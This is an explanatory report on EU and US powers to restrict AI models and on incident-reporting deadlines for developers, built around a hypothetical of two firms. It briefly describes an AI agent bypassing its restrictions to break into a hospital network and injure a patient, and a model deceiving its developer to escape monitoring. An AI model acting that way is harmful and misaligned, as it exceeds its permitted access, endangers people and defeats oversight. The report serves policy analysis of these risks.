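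The Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and has had power to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, then require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that refuses a required measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

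If two firms sold the same hazardous capability, the Commission could send both the same demand on the same day. Neither would need to trust the other to act, and complying would not make them a cartel. But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish its tests or talks, and an EU order would not remove the capability outside the EU.

The United States has no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release and expressly created no licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The government based its June order against Anthropic on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the Commerce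 Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. The government merely asked OpenAI to limit its new models.

Export controls can remove a model quickly, but they are poorly suited to the purpose because an American attacker is as dangerous as a foreign one. The next company could also go to court before complying, because the controls' legal basis is in doubt.

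A judge can also order a company to stop. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Such an order would apply to all five companies at once, but the nonprofits would have to win first.

Several bills would add powers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require a way to shut down the most powerful systems. Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and that a business group wanted the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. None of the proposals had become law when Tam surveyed them in *United States*, an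 overview of frontier AI rules.

### When must a developer report?

The table covers the main reporting duties for developers of the most powerful models. The European deadlines given in days come from a code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
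|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same | 2 days after learning the model was involved | Same, for signatories |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | Same | 5 days | Same |
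| EU code of practice | A death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
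| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | 1 January 2027 |

In California, a "critical safety incident" includes death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts too, if this materially raises a catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition is similar. A model that breaks into a company without hurting anyone would often fall outside both definitions. The break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 mostly look like this, so California's 15-day reporting deadline probably didn't apply to them.

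### One incident at two firms

Suppose developers A and B both sell AI agents in California, New York and the EU, and both have signed the European code. Their agents share the same flaw. On 1 March 2027, A's agent bypasses its restrictions while working for a customer and breaks into a hospital's network. The break-in delays an operation and a patient is injured, but the hospital recovers its systems. A traces the break-in to its agent on 11 March. B found the flaw in its own agent on 5 March, during a routine test in which nobody was hurt.

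A must tell New York by 14 March, the EU by 16 March and California by 26 March. If A would otherwise have kept quiet for months, as a firm with a private gain might, the law requires it to tell officials sooner. But the law doesn't shorten the ten days A took to find the cause, because every deadline is counted from when A has the relevant knowledge. A could also be slow to admit that it had "determined" anything.

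B doesn't have to report the flaw it found, because the deadlines in the table start only after an incident. If B's agent had also broken into a company's systems, without injuring anyone, B would have had to tell the EU within five days but probably wouldn't have had to tell either state.

B may also not hear about A's report, because none of these rules requires officials to warn a rival that might have the same flaw. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. If officials passed on A's report promptly, they could remove much of the delay caused by firms learning of a hazard on different days.

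Reporting an incident doesn't oblige either firm to withdraw anything, so both agents stay on sale throughout. A may still hesitate to withdraw first, and B may still hope to gain A's customers. The Commission could require both firms to act in Europe, but only after investigating. For the American market, A could lawfully warn B about the flaw if the 2015 cyber-sharing act was still in force and covered the flaw. Each firm would then be safest deciding alone whether to switch off its agent.
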